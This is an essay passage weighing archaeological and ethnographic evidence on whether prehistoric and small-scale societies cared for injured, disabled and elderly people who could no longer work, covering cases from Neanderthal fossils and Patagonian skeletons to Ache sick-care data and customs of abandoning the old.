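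Murphy, Davis and colleagues (2023), who treat bone injuries and infections, think surgery very unlikely. In *Common orthopaedic trauma may explain 31,000-year-old remains*, they point out that a surgeon without metal tools would have found it much easier to cut through the ankle joint than through the shinbone. They think the child probably broke the leg just above the ankle, the wound became infected, and the dying foot came away by itself or somebody cut it free. Vlok, Maloney and colleagues (2023) answer in *Reply to: Common orthopaedic trauma may explain 31,000-year-old remains* that the leg ended too high for that kind of fracture and that the stump lacks the usual signs of chronic bone infection. *From Trauma to Innovation*, a history of amputation in people and animals, still lists the case as the earliest documented medical amputation.

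The dispute over surgery has little effect on the evidence for care. After an amputation, someone would have had to feed the child and keep the wound clean for weeks, and an infected fracture could have required even longer nursing. Murphy and colleagues reject the amputation but still infer "enormous kin support", although nothing in the bones shows that the helpers were kin.

It is less certain how much care the youth needed in later years. The bones in both legs are thin, which suggests that the youth seldom walked, and the country around the cave is steep and rocky. Vlok and colleagues also report infection in the right leg. But somebody who mostly sits in camp can still make tools, prepare food and mind children. The youth may have needed full nursing for a few months and accommodation of their limited mobility after that.

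In *A New Application of the Bioarchaeology of Care Approach*, Vlok, Paz and colleagues studied a middle-aged man from Napa in the central Philippines who lived in the Metal Period, after bronze and iron had reached the islands. He had a severe injury to his right leg and probably could not get his own food or keep himself clean. The abstract in Southeast Asian Archaeology's *Vlok et al on a case of disability care* says only that he needed help "for some period of time" before he died. That could mean months rather than years, and his companions may have expected him to recover. Vlok and colleagues also infer that his community valued keeping injured people alive, but one man is weak evidence for that.

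In *Nutritional deficiency contributing to physical impairment of an individual*, Boucher, Hussin and colleagues describe another Metal Period burial, of a young man with scurvy who lived in the northern Philippines between about 2,000 and 1,800 years ago. According to Archaeology magazine's *Scurvy Detected on 2,000-Year-Old Remains from the Philippines*, his hip joint had fused, and he would have needed soft food and regular turning. Other adults at the site had beads, pots or metal objects in their graves, but excavators found none in his. If grave goods reflected a person's standing, people may have nursed a man whom they did not rank very highly. However, his grave may have held goods that have since decayed.

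### A whole sample from Patagonia

All these skeletons attracted attention because they are unusual. Bernacer reports that Tilley has described 38 such cases from across 1.77 million years, and that she considers them a very small proportion of the thousands of known skeletons with signs of survival after a disabling condition. But even thousands of survivors cannot show how often people helped. Suppose ten foragers in ten different bands broke their backs, and nine of the bands left the injured person behind. Those nine would have died before their bones had time to change, probably without a grave, so only the tenth would become known as a case of prehistoric compassion.

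A survey of every skeleton in a sample is more informative because it includes people who had only minor injuries or nothing wrong with them. In 2025, Victoria Romano, Gustavo Flensborg and Alejandro Serna published a survey of 3,179 bones from 189 hunter-gatherers in northern Patagonia. They looked for fractures and dislocations and used the Index of Care to judge how much help each injury required. According to a summary from the scientific publisher JoVE, about 20 per cent of the people had an injury, and most injuries were mild.

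Archaeology magazine's *Injuries Suffered by Hunter-Gatherers in Argentina Analyzed* (2025) reports that about 18 per cent of the injuries were limb fractures that probably incapacitated the person for three to five months, and about 13 per cent needed more than six months of care. One person lived for years after damaging and dislocating a hip. If each injured person had one injury, there were about 38 injuries, of which about seven needed three to five months of care and five needed longer. That would be roughly a dozen people out of 189, or 6 per cent. In a band of 30, about two people would have had such an injury at some point in their lives.

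The true figure is probably higher. The sample averages only 17 bones per person, out of the 206 in a complete adult skeleton, so many injuries must have been on bones that have not survived.

These people almost certainly lived between about 2050 BC and AD 1700, some of them after Europeans had reached South America. The magazine dates them to between 4000 and 250 BC, but it seems to have mistaken years before present, which archaeologists count back from 1950, for years BC. The study places them in the Late Holocene, which began only about 4,200 years ago, too late for a date of 4000 BC.

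These people were mobile, so a group could have moved camp several times during three to five months of care. According to the summary on JoVE, severe injuries could disrupt the group's daily life. Helping was therefore a burden on the group, at least for a while, and people did it often enough that about a dozen cases appear in a fairly small sample.

*Possible complications associated with bone fractures*, a similar survey from southern Patagonia, found fewer injuries. Of 147 people, 14 had fractures, and six of these had complications such as infection or badly healed bone. The study suggests that those with limb injuries may have needed help, but leaves this for later research.

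Tilley says that her method works only for individual cases, because most diseases leave no mark on bone and nobody can know how many people in a community were ill. Romano and her colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only injuries to bone, but they still cannot count people who broke a leg on the move and died where they fell. Even an unhealed fracture would not show that someone went without care, since the person may have died of the injury despite being helped.

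The survey bears on the argument that a motive to help could have overshot its original purpose. In the made-up example of injured companions, long-term help for everyone was the better policy only if fewer than about 7 per cent of cases were hopeless. About 13 per cent of the Patagonian injuries needed more than six months of care, but some of the people with these injuries must have recovered well enough to work, so the share of hopeless cases could have been above or below 7 per cent. The share would be higher if it included strokes, blindness and dementia, which don't appear in the survey.

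### Who could have repaid the help?

Most of the injured Patagonians could work again, so the expectation of a return explains their care about as well as their need does. The survey is good evidence that foragers supported each other through months of incapacity, but it provides little evidence of what they did for someone who would never work again.

Apart from Man Bac 9, the best such case is a boy who died at Windover in Florida about 7,500 years ago, aged about 15. He had severe spina bifida, a condition in which the spine does not close properly around the spinal cord before birth. His arms and legs had wasted, he had gradually lost feeling and movement, and he had a serious long-term infection in his right leg. His people moved with the seasons, which would have made him much harder to look after than Man Bac 9. The main uncertainty is when he became unable to walk. If that happened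 only in his last year or two, his family may have spent most of his childhood hoping that he would manage.

These two cases are strong evidence against the idea that people cared only for those who would produce food again. Carers may still have benefited in other ways, such as by gaining a good reputation or some assurance that others would do the same for them. Nothing suggests that Man Bac 9 had lost his speech, so he could have offered company or advice. Almost anyone who lost their job to machines could offer these too.

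It is harder to tell whether carers helped these disabled people because they needed it or because they were kin, since none of them is known to have lived in a group without relatives. Ancient DNA could show which people buried near a disabled person were family, as it did at Romito.

DNA might also show how often people failed to help. Birth defects and serious chronic diseases are rare in foragers' skeletons, as we would expect if parents often chose not to raise frail newborns. But many of those babies would have died anyway, and infants' bones decay easily. Fernandes and colleagues suggest using their approach to measure how common rare genetic diseases were in ancient populations. Conditions like Romito 2's form of dwarfism would be especially informative, because babies do not normally die of them. If most of the affected children in a cemetery had died within days of birth, their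 parents may well have killed or abandoned them.

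## Do the older fossils show care, and was it care for the unproductive?

Except for the child from Cova Negra, the people in these cases all lived within the last 31,000 years. Some archaeologists trace care for the severely impaired back to early members of our genus nearly 1.8 million years ago. But the people these older fossils come from may have survived without help, as wild apes sometimes do after terrible injuries. Or they may have had help but also done plenty of useful work, in which case the fossils are poor evidence of care for people who gave nothing back.

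### Toothless jaws

The oldest case comes from Dmanisi in Georgia. *Anthropology: the earliest toothless hominin skull* (Lordkipanidze, Vekua and colleagues, 2005) describes an early human who died about 1.77 million years ago with a single tooth left. Bone had filled in nearly all the other sockets, so most of the teeth had fallen out years earlier. Soft plants were probably scarce in the temperate winters, but the inhabitants used stone tools to cut meat and break open bones. The researchers suggested that this individual survived by eating soft foods such as marrow and brain, by getting help from others, or both.

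Lebel, Trinkaus and colleagues (2001), in *Comparative morphology and paleobiology of Middle Pleistocene human remains*, made a firmer claim about Aubesier 11, a partial Neanderthal jaw, between 169,000 and 191,000 years old, from a French rock shelter. Its owner had lost many teeth, and disease had damaged the bone. The researchers concluded that the person had been unable to chew for at least the last six months of life. They thought that companions had supplied fruit and other soft foods, and had pounded or cooked the meat.

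David DeGusta, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, tested this inference by looking for wild monkeys and apes in the same condition. According to Science News' *Care-Worn Fossils* (2002), he found a spider monkey that had lived for at least six months after losing most of its teeth, and several chimpanzees that had survived for months, possibly years, with fewer than half of theirs. A 1936 report described a chimpanzee and a monkey with almost no teeth. Nobody supposes that other animals prepared food for them. DeGusta concluded that the same damage in a Neanderthal is not a sign of care.

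Lebel and Trinkaus replied that most of these animals had lost fewer than 60 per cent of their teeth. Those with the worst losses lived in the tropics and ate soft plants, whereas Neanderthals ate a lot of meat. Trinkaus added that baboons and ring-tailed lemurs that lose most of their teeth soon die or disappear from their groups.

Evidence from a bonobo called Sting has since weakened this reply. Surbeck (2020), in *A toothless bonobo skull challenges the notion of alternative subsistence strategies*, reports that Sting had no teeth when he died in the Congolese forest in 2018. His tooth sockets had almost completely disappeared, so he must have lived without teeth for a long time. Observers had followed his group for nearly three years and never saw its members raid crops, which rules out a diet of soft fruit from village fields.

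Sting also took no part in the 62 food-sharing events that the observers recorded. This is weak evidence that others did not feed him, because he was present in only 5.3 per cent of the hourly checks and, at that rate, would have been nearby for about three of the events. But adult bonobos get little of their food from each other, and Sting was the lowest-ranking male, whom others often threatened or attacked, so it is unlikely that other bonobos were keeping him alive.

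Individual animals can show only that survival without teeth is possible. If help kept toothless people alive, severe tooth loss should be more common in humans than in apes of the same age. *A comparison of antemortem tooth loss in human hunter‐gatherers and non‐human catarrhines* (Gilmore, 2013) tested this in a large sample of human foragers, chimpanzees, orangutans and baboons. Humans had lost the most teeth, partly because they live longer. After Gilmore adjusted for age, humans were still more likely than chimpanzees to have lost teeth, but the gap was smaller and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. A fossil with few teeth may therefore have belonged to someone who was simply old, though Gilmore's results don't rule out an effect of care or cooking.

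Trinkaus and Villotte (2017), in *External auditory exostoses and hearing loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal*, object that the argument about teeth overlooks the widespread infection in the jaws of the Dmanisi and Aubesier individuals. This infection would have made eating harder and more painful. But DeGusta says that some of the wild primates he studied had just as much bone disease, and people today vary widely in how well they cope with untreated dental disease.

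Surbeck is right that tooth loss is not strong evidence of care. The Dmanisi individual may well have needed help, because it had to survive Georgian winters and apes do not, but we cannot tell from a skull and jaw. Even if companions helped, nothing suggests that either individual was unproductive. A person without teeth can still dig up roots, crack bones for marrow and pound meat.

### Better evidence of help

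Trinkaus and Villotte accept much of the sceptics' case. Apes can survive with one eye, and those that have lost a hand or foot in a snare can still climb and forage, though less well. So a Neanderthal with a badly healed arm or a blind eye may have survived without help. But they reject a popular comparison with macaques born with malformed limbs, because people were feeding those animals.

A woman of the early African human species *Homo ergaster* died in Kenya about 1.6 million years ago with signs of vitamin A poisoning. Tilley's *Annotated bibliography of archaeological reports specifically identifying the possibility of health-related care* quotes researchers who say she lived for weeks or months after blood clots and pain had immobilised her. Somebody must have brought her water and kept predators away. If the diagnosis is correct, this is much better evidence of help than the Dmanisi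 skull, because it is much harder to survive alone when one cannot move. However, her illness was fairly short, and her companions may have expected her to recover.

At Sima de los Huesos in northern Spain, where early Neanderthals lived about 430,000 years ago, a child whose skull had fused too early survived to at least age five. This deformed its head and probably impaired its mental development. Ape mothers sometimes keep disabled infants alive, but this child was well past infancy. But like the child from Cova Negra, it died at an age when adults feed healthy children too. An elderly man from the same site had a damaged hip that would have made walking extremely painful. Surbeck accepts that fossils with signs of mental or physical disability might be evidence of care, because researchers know of no similar cases in other primates.

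Help for seriously impaired people is therefore probably several hundred thousand years old, and may be much older. This does not show whether those people were unproductive.

### Did disabled people contribute nothing?

Dettwyler (1991), in *Can paleopathology provide evidence for "compassion"?*, argues that archaeologists were too quick to present Shanidar 1 (a Neanderthal from Iraq), Romito 2 and the Windover boy as unproductive people whom others supported out of compassion. Dettwyler thinks this view rests on unexamined assumptions about how many unproductive people a group normally has, what disabled people can do, and whether helping them survive is always right.

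She told Science News that unproductive people are common, because every group supports babies, children, and women in late pregnancy or just after birth. So foragers were used to feeding people who brought in no food, and one more dependant need not have been a crisis. But children grow up and new mothers soon return to work, so her examples don't show that a group would feed someone who would never work again.

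Her point about ability is stronger. In Mali, where she did fieldwork, many people had disabilities from polio, leprosy or untreated injuries. Some of them looked after relatives' children, spun cotton or worked as traditional healers. She also thinks that Romito 2 could have kept up with the band, or caught up later, because in some African groups children as young as five walk with their mothers on long foraging trips. David Frayer, who led the original study of Romito 2 and inferred that others had helped, later agreed with her that archaeologists, including himself, had jumped to conclusions.

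The bones of one disabled woman suggest that she worked hard. She died about 26,600 years ago at Dolní Věstonice, in the present-day Czech Republic. A disorder she was born with had left her with bowed limbs of unequal length. She was seriously ill several times as a child and must have needed care. Yet her arm and leg bones were robust, and she had severe arthritis in her arms. The researchers who studied her think she travelled long distances and carried heavy loads, as other members of her group did.

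Dettwyler's argument weakens the case against the premise but does not support the premise itself. If disabled people worked, feeding them is not evidence that foragers cared for the unproductive. But even if they did work, their companions may have fed them for other reasons. People who received food were also not necessarily treated well. Dettwyler saw disabled people in Mali being beaten and jeered at, and children crippled by polio crawling to school.

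### Shanidar 1 and La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1

Shanidar 1 died about 50,000 years ago, probably in his forties. Long before his death, a blow had crushed the bone around his left eye and probably damaged his sight. He had lost his right forearm and hand, and injuries to his right knee and foot affected his walk. Trinkaus and Villotte add that he was hard of hearing. Bony growths had bridged the opening of his right ear, which would have trapped wax and dirt and made that ear effectively deaf. Growths in his left ear probably reduced its hearing too. Researchers examined his ears in Baghdad in the 1970s without X-rays and have not been able to re-examine them, so the degree of deafness is an estimate.

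Trinkaus and Villotte's case for help depends on the combination of these problems. A man might manage alone with one eye or one arm, but one with all these impairments would have been easy prey for the large carnivores around Shanidar. This seems right, though some of the help he needed may have taken little effort. Companions who kept a fire going and shouted when they saw a predator would have done so for their own safety anyway.

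La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1, a man who lived in south-western France between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, was probably under 40 when he died. He had lost many teeth and had arthritis in his jaw, spine and both shoulders. His most serious problem was his left hip, which had badly degenerated and was probably infected. *Calculated or caring?* (Spikins, Needham and colleagues, 2018) summarises a bioarchaeology of care analysis by Tilley, a co-author of the paper. Tilley infers that other people nursed the man through fevers and severe pain, found him food he could eat, and did not leave him behind when they moved camp.

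The table compares the probable abilities of these two men with those of La Ferrassie 1, another Neanderthal from south-western France, who became seriously ill late in life.

| Person | Work he could no longer do | Work he could probably still do |
|---|---|---|
| Shanidar 1 | Most hunting, and any task that needs two hands | Gathering plants, cooking, tending fires, minding children |
| La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1 | Hunting, and carrying loads between camps | Preparing food, making tools or clothing, minding children |
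| La Ferrassie 1, in his last months | Hunting and foraging, and eventually most work in camp | Very little |

The list for Shanidar 1 leaves out toolmaking, which people often suggest as work for a disabled man. Shaping stone usually takes two hands, and Trinkaus and Villotte point out that toolmakers also rely on the sound of each blow. The tasks on the list are plausible, but nobody has evidence that he did any of them. La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1 would have become less able to work as infection weakened him over his last year.

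Some researchers have gone further and treated the men's survival as evidence that they were useful. Trinkaus and Zimmerman (1982), in *Trauma among the Shanidar Neandertals*, wrote that Shanidar 1 and another injured man from the cave could not have helped to get food, so they "must have contributed in a more indirect manner". This reasoning is circular if the aim is to find out whether people supported only useful companions, because it assumes that men who were supported must have been useful.

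Both men are better evidence that groups accepted smaller contributions than that they supported people who contributed nothing. Their companions apparently tolerated a large drop in hunting ability, perhaps for many years in Shanidar 1's case. This suggests that a man who could not hunt did not necessarily lose his place in the group, though everyone may still have had to contribute something.

### Did Neanderthals help only those who would recover?

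Some archaeologists think Neanderthals helped each other selectively, nursing companions who were likely to be useful again and abandoning the rest. This is the expected-return hypothesis applied to Neanderthals. Thomas Wynn and Frederick Coolidge accept that Neanderthals cared for each other but call their attitudes "callous".

The main evidence for abandonment is that surprisingly few Neanderthals had severe lower-leg injuries when they died. Berger and Trinkaus (1995), in *Patterns of Trauma among the Neandertals*, compared Neanderthal injuries with those of several more recent groups. The closest match was with rodeo riders, who also have many head and neck injuries. In another 1995 work, Trinkaus suggested that Neanderthals had often abandoned older people who could no longer keep up, especially those with badly injured legs. According to Science News' *Water tubing accidents, table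 run-ins cause Neandertal-like injuries*, he later added that Neanderthals who could not walk may have been left to die before they reached the rock shelters where most fossils come from.

Spikins and colleagues give three replies. The first is that the sample is so small that the shortage of leg injuries could be due to chance. Berger and Trinkaus had themselves listed small samples and poor preservation among the possible reasons for the pattern.

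Their second reply is that several Neanderthals had recovered from serious leg injuries. La Ferrassie 1 and a young woman buried near him both had broken leg bones that healed, as did a Neanderthal from Tabun, in Israel. Spikins and colleagues say that people who could walk again may have had particularly good care. This is good evidence that Neanderthals didn't abandon everyone with a broken leg. But it doesn't count against the more selective version, because we would expect the same recoveries if they helped people who were likely to recover.

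Finally, Spikins and colleagues point out that caves such as Shanidar are hard to reach even for healthy people. Someone who could not walk may have stayed in a more accessible place, with companions who brought food, and died there. It is also possible that the person was left behind, as Trinkaus suggests. Either way, few such skeletons would end up in caves, so we cannot tell from their shortage which explanation is correct. Spikins and colleagues call theirs "far more probable", but that judgement depends mainly on their wider view of how Neanderthals lived.

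Care for the dying is better evidence that carers were not calculating what they would get back. La Ferrassie 1 had a bone condition that usually results from serious lung or heart disease, and he had probably had it for two to 14 months when he died. Tilley infers that he became too weak to find food and eventually to walk short distances. Someone must have fed him, and he would have needed nursing during the worst episodes. She argues that his companions would at some point have realised he was not going to recover, and that their only aim could then have been to make dying easier.

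The underlying disease is uncertain, and we do not know when his companions gave up hope of his recovery. If they did so only in the last few weeks, they cared for him without hope for a much shorter time than the people who looked after Man Bac 9 for about ten years. They may also have felt they owed something to a man who had probably hunted for them for decades. But repaying past help is different from expecting future work, and if they had fed only those who would be useful again, they would have stopped feeding him before he died. They also buried him soon after his death, while his joints were still intact.

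Spikins and colleagues also argue, much as Tooby and Cosmides do about dangerous work, that Neanderthals could hardly have hunted as they did without confidence that others would look after them. At La Cotte de St Brelade in Jersey, one layer contains the remains of at least 11 mammoths and two woolly rhinoceroses, which were dangerous to hunt at close range. The argument explains care for injured hunters better than care for people who had never hunted.

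Even the strongest Neanderthal cases may reflect care for family rather than care for anyone in need. At El Sidrón in northern Spain, archaeologists found the remains of 13 Neanderthals who seem to have lived in one group about 49,000 years ago, and their DNA suggests they were closely related. If this was typical, most of the people available to nurse a disabled Neanderthal were relatives. Spikins and colleagues reasonably expect strong bonds in such small, close groups, but the family ties also make it difficult to infer how Neanderthals would have treated a helpless person from outside the family.

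Neither side can show what Neanderthals usually did. The shortage of leg injuries is weak evidence of abandonment, and the cases of recovery are weak evidence that carers didn't weigh what they would get in return. La Ferrassie 1 is fairly good evidence that at least one group kept supporting a man who had no prospect of being useful again.

### Why refusals are hard to find

A larger collection of similar skeletons would not solve the problem because of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by only the members that made it through a selection process. People whom others abandon usually die before their injuries can heal, so few of their skeletons would show healing. Burial adds to the bias because it protects bones from scavengers and weather, and people are more likely to bury someone they have stayed with to the end.

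Suppose Neanderthals abandoned 800 of 1,000 disabled companions, and nursed and buried the other 200. If archaeologists find one in 50 of the buried skeletons but only one in 1,000 of those left in the open, they will have four people who received care and probably one, or none, who did not. They might then conclude that Neanderthals usually cared for the disabled, even though Neanderthals had abandoned four out of five. These numbers are invented because we do not know the real ones.

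The number of injuries is also unknown. Some researchers estimate that 80 to 95 per cent of Neanderthals had a serious injury before they died, but Spikins and colleagues regard such figures as largely speculative.

Bias can also make care look rarer than it was. If people who could not walk stayed in the valleys with their carers, as Spikins and colleagues suggest, many well-supported people are missing too. Survivorship bias is a reason not to estimate how common care was, but individuals who clearly had help are still evidence of care.

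EARTH Magazine reports a study that found similar rates of head injury in Neanderthals and early modern humans, but the injured Neanderthals were more likely to have died before 30. The researchers suggest that Neanderthals either were injured younger or died sooner after an injury. If they died sooner, poorer care is one possible reason, but worse injuries or poorer health could also explain it.

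### Did Margaret Mead say it?

In a popular story, a student asks the anthropologist Margaret Mead for the earliest sign of civilisation. She says it is a healed femur, or thighbone, because no animal survives a broken leg long enough for it to heal, so someone must have cared for the injured person.

The fact-checking site Snopes could not find a recording or any writing by Mead that confirms this, and rates the story "Unproven". The earliest known version is in a 1980 book by the surgeon Paul Brand, who said he remembered it from one of her lectures. Mead had died two years earlier. In the 1960s, an interviewer asked her when a culture becomes a civilisation, and she instead talked about great cities, an elaborate division of labour and record-keeping. She may still have told the story in a lecture.

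The biology in the story is wrong in any case. In *Did Margaret Mead Think a Healed Femur Was the Earliest Sign of Civilization?*, the anthropologist Gideon Lasco notes that healed bones occur throughout the animal kingdom, though some studies suggest they are rare in adult primates. Apes can survive severe injuries. When the anthropologist Bruce Latimer X-rayed ape skeletons in a Cleveland museum, he found that about 12 per cent of the injuries listed as natural fractures were healed gunshot wounds.

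A healed human femur can still be good evidence of help, depending on where the bone broke and how far the person could move. La Ferrassie 1, who lived more than 40,000 years ago, broke the top of his right femur years before his final illness, and Tilley thinks he needed some support for up to two or three months. But he walked again, and his companions could reasonably have hoped that he would, so the healed femur is much weaker evidence of care for the unproductive than the months when he was dying.

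## What happens in small-scale societies when an adult can no longer work?

Anthropologists, unlike archaeologists, can ask who brought food to a man with a broken ankle and who stayed away. Most of their research on helping concerns adults who were back at work within days or weeks, so helpers could expect something in return. Their evidence of neglect and killing mostly concerns newborns and old people in permanent decline. Researchers have seldom studied both kinds of treatment in the same community, but they have among the Ache of Paraguay.

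### Short illnesses

People in small-scale societies lose many working days to illness and injury. *It's a Wonderful Life* (Gurven, Allen-Arave and colleagues, 2000) reports that Ache adults on one reservation were sick on about 6.5 per cent of days over three months, a rate of 24 days a year. Among the Yora of Peru, men were ill or injured on 8 per cent of days. Efe men and women in Central Africa complained of some ailment on more than a fifth of days, although a person with a thorn in the foot can often still do some work.

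A few of these episodes would kill most people who had to cope alone. *Patterns of Shiwiar Health Insults Indicate That Provisioning During Health Crises Reduces Juvenile Mortality* (Sugiyama 2004) describes the illnesses and injuries that the Shiwiar, who forage and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, had suffered before adulthood. About half of the people for whom Sugiyama had data on recovery times had survived something that would probably have killed them without extended help. More than 80 per cent were born after one of their parents had suffered such an episode. If Sugiyama's judgements are right, most of these people were born only because somebody had looked after one of their parents.

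Nobody can be sure which patients would have died without care, since wild apes sometimes recover from severe injuries without help. Even if Sugiyama was wrong about half the cases, about a quarter of the people he studied would have died before they grew up. But many patients recovered and had children, so the Shiwiar figures don't show how people treat someone who will never recover.

Gurven and colleagues studied who helps the sick, and why, among the Ache, who lived entirely by hunting and gathering until they came into lasting contact with outsiders in the mid-1970s. By 1998, 117 Ache were living in 24 households at Arroyo Bandera, a settlement where they farmed but still went on long foraging trips. The researchers recorded 380 distributions of food there and asked 50 adults about the last time they had been so hurt that they had to stay in bed, and who had fed them. Thirty-nine described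 an episode, which had typically lasted three or four days. Most had been ill, about a quarter had been injured, and a few had just given birth.

All 39 patients had received food from at least one person. The average patient had 2.4 helpers, of whom 1.7 came from outside the nuclear family, though some of these may have been siblings or grown children from other households. The researchers then grouped the patients by how much they produced and what share of it they gave away.

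| Output | Share given away | Number of people | Average amount given to others | Help when laid up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | 7 | 68.8 kg | High |
| Low | Large | 12 | 10.1 kg | High |
| Low | Small | 17 | 3.8 kg | Lower |
| High | Small | 3 | 42.8 kg | Lowest |

People who gave away a larger share of their food received more help when they were sick or injured, but how much they produced made little difference. Productive but stingy people received the least help, even though they had given others about four times as much food as generous low producers had. This is evidence against the idea that people receive care according to how much they produce, although only three people were both productive and stingy.

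The finding about generosity is less secure than it looks. The typical adult gave away 87 per cent of what he or she produced, but this apparently includes food for the household, because the typical family gave only half of its food to other families. When the researchers counted only what families gave to each other, generosity seemed to matter less. It is also uncertain whether people were generous before they fell ill, because the researchers measured generosity in 1998 and some of the illnesses were earlier, one by 14 years. Some people may have become generous because they expected to need help.

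Expected return explains these results fairly well. Someone who shares freely now will probably share again next week, and nearly all the patients recovered within days. Men under 35 also had more helpers on average (3.4) than women over 35 (1.7). This fits expected return too, since young men had the most years of hunting ahead of them, but Gurven and colleagues point out that it also matches the relative status of these groups on Ache reservations.

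Two patients had been ill much longer than the others, one for two months and one for four years. Both had received food from nine people, but both were in the generous group, so we cannot tell how a stingy person would have fared over the same period. The four-year illness suggests that Ache helpers did not give up just because recovery was slow. In the study's mathematical model, however, helpers benefit from feeding a sick companion only if the food makes a big enough difference to the patient and they can expect enough from the patient after recovery, so the model would not predict much help in a hopeless case.

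### Help without debts among the Maasai

A Maasai herder in East Africa who has lost animals to drought or disease can ask an *osotua* partner for livestock. Partners are supposed to help when asked and to ask only when they are in need, and the gift creates no debt. The Maasai also make ordinary loans, called *esile*, which they expect people to repay.

Researchers have compared these two arrangements in computer simulations. Each simulated herder starts with a herd slightly above the minimum needed to survive, and drops out if the herd stays below that minimum for too long, such as two rounds in a row. According to the Human Generosity Project's *What are "Need-Based Transfers"?*, partners who keep accounts share their risks better than herders who never help each other, but partners who give according to need share risks better still, and more of them survive.

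Suppose disease kills most of a man's cattle one year, and drought kills the replacements the next. A partner who keeps accounts may refuse to lend him more until he repays the first loan, which he cannot do without cattle. An osotua partner would help both times if he had animals to spare.

The simulations also suggest that need-based sharing can survive when some people take more than they should. *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* simulated partners who broke the rules. Refusing to help always did long-term harm, and did more in larger partnerships, but asking for animals without needing them did little or none.

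Osotua is good evidence that people can help each other for years without keeping accounts. But osotua partners are herders who each own animals and could each be the next to lose them, much like hunters who pool risk. A herder who is paralysed for life is in a different position. The Human Generosity Project thinks the Maasai use both osotua and loans because people can plan ahead for some needs but not others. The paralysed herder's need is predictable, since he will need help every year, but he may never be able to repay a loan. Neither arrangement fits him well, so he would probably have to rely on his family.

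### Work, respect and property in old age

Old people usually decline gradually, and in many small communities they move to lighter work long before they stop. Much of the evidence on how others treat them comes from the American scholar Leo Simmons's 1945 survey of 71 peoples. His later article, *Aging in Primitive Societies*, gives many examples of their work. Old Inuit couples in the far north of Greenland went to the cliffs every summer to help store bird meat for the winter. An old Chippewa man would keep watch at night and feed the fire while his family slept. In the Inca empire, which was not a small-scale society, old people who were unfit for other work scared birds away from the crops, and only the sick and decrepit could eat without working. This rule resembles Susskind's standard that everyone who can contribute has to try.

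Simmons's conclusion was close to the premise. He thought old people were safest where they and the young depended on each other, and most in danger when they became "unnecessary to, and cut off from, the interests of the young". He speculated that young people in modern societies might eventually manage very well without them.

In *Cultural Transmission, Property Rights, and Treatment of the Elderly*, the economists Baker and Jacobsen (2024) turned Simmons's records into numerical scores. Societies tended to treat old people better where old people did more productive work, including childcare and household tasks (a correlation of 0.38), and where they provided more knowledge and advice (0.43). These correlations are moderate. Old people's work on its own would account for about 14 per cent of the variation in treatment, and their knowledge and advice on its own for about 18 per cent.

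The correlations are between whole societies, so they cannot show that an old person who stopped working lost support while a neighbour who kept working did not. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because old people who eat well can stay fit enough to work for longer. Good treatment also had a slightly stronger correlation, of 0.45, with flattering beliefs about old people, such as portrayals of them as heroes or as children's friends. Baker and Jacobsen argue that parents put effort into teaching their children to value the old, and that the children later repay them in proportion to that effort. If so, families support old people partly in return for what those people did decades earlier, whatever they produce now.

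Some taboos reserved certain foods for old people. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari held that ostrich eggs were too dangerous for younger people to eat but safe for elders with special powers. The Chukchi of Siberia thought that reindeer milk harmed the young. Simmons noticed that old people often manipulated such taboos for their own benefit. Elders did not have to produce anything to receive this food, but they did need enough authority for others to keep believing the taboo.

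Property could protect old people even when they were frail, because the community would enforce an owner's rights. A widow with cattle had bargaining power over relatives who wanted the animals, even if she could no longer work. Simmons thought that property had saved many old people's lives, but Baker and Jacobsen found almost no correlation (0.05) between good treatment of old people and a score that combined property rights, trade and the use of money. The score may be too crude to test his idea, since trade and money do little for an old person who owns nothing.

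### Abandonment and killing

Many societies nevertheless abandoned or killed some of their old people. Simmons found reports of customary violent deaths of old people among nearly a third of his 71 peoples. Sokolovsky's *Status of Older People* reports that the anthropologist Anthony Glascock found that about a fifth of the societies in a worldwide sample killed old people, and 84 per cent treated them unsupportively in some way. The Union of International Associations' online encyclopedia cites a comparison of about 95 societies, of which 13 killed infirm old people and nine abandoned them or left them exposed.

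These figures count societies, so they do not show how likely an old person was to die this way. According to Sokolovsky, only about 3 per cent of people in a typical tribal village were over 65. A community of 300 would therefore have about nine such people. If it killed one of them every 20 years, it could count as a society that killed the old, even though nearly all its old people died in other ways. Another community might routinely underfeed its frailest members and never appear in the figures for killing.

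Glascock also found that the same society often both supported old people and killed them. People in many societies distinguished between old people who were still active and the decrepit, who could no longer manage basic tasks, and they mainly hastened the deaths of the decrepit. A woman who was greatly respected at 60 might be in danger by 75. This is the evidence from small-scale societies that best fits the premise that care depends on productivity, because people were most at risk when they could contribute least. But decrepit people also needed more help, were harder to move and had less time left to live, so their low output may not have been why others hastened their deaths.

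The simplest method was to move camp and leave the person behind. Simmons reports that relatives in many places left water, food, fuel and a lighted fire. Many old people reportedly urged their families to go, explaining that they had done the same to their own parents. Simmons also quotes a 1916 account of the Labrador Inuit, who treated old people with great respect but killed those who found life a burden, usually at the old person's own wish. In some societies, relatives wanted to give up the custom before the old people did.

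Such consent is difficult to interpret. An old man who knows that his family cannot carry him, and who has lived with the custom all his life, has very little choice. Simmons also found that a willing death brought distinct honour in only about half of the societies that killed old people. But if an old person asked to die and the family reluctantly agreed, the killing is poor evidence that the family had stopped caring.

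Shalinsky and Glascock, in *Killing infants and the aged in nonindustrial societies*, offer another explanation of how people could kill those they were supposed to look after. In the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographic reports, they found that people saw the decrepit old, and babies they considered defective, as passing between one state and another. People did not consider them complete members of society, so they did not regard killing them as murder. This suggests that people felt bound to protect full members and could kill only those they had placed outside the group. But they might have adopted the belief afterwards to make a painful decision easier to live with.

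### How far can we trust the reports?

Some stories about killing the old are probably legends. People seem to enjoy believing that their ancestors, or foreigners, were heartless towards the old. Japanese folklore tells of families who carried old relatives up a mountain and left them to die, but there is no evidence that this was ever common. Swedish stories describe cliffs from which old people jumped or were pushed, and at least one researcher argues that this never happened. Serbia has similar tales.

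Ethnographic reports are better evidence than folklore, but many also rely on hearsay. In a 2001 review of the sources on Native North America, Anja Schulte criticised them for this and for copying earlier accounts without saying so. A rumour repeated by three travellers can easily be counted in a survey as three independent reports. Schulte did find some good evidence of killing, and thought it could support serious research.

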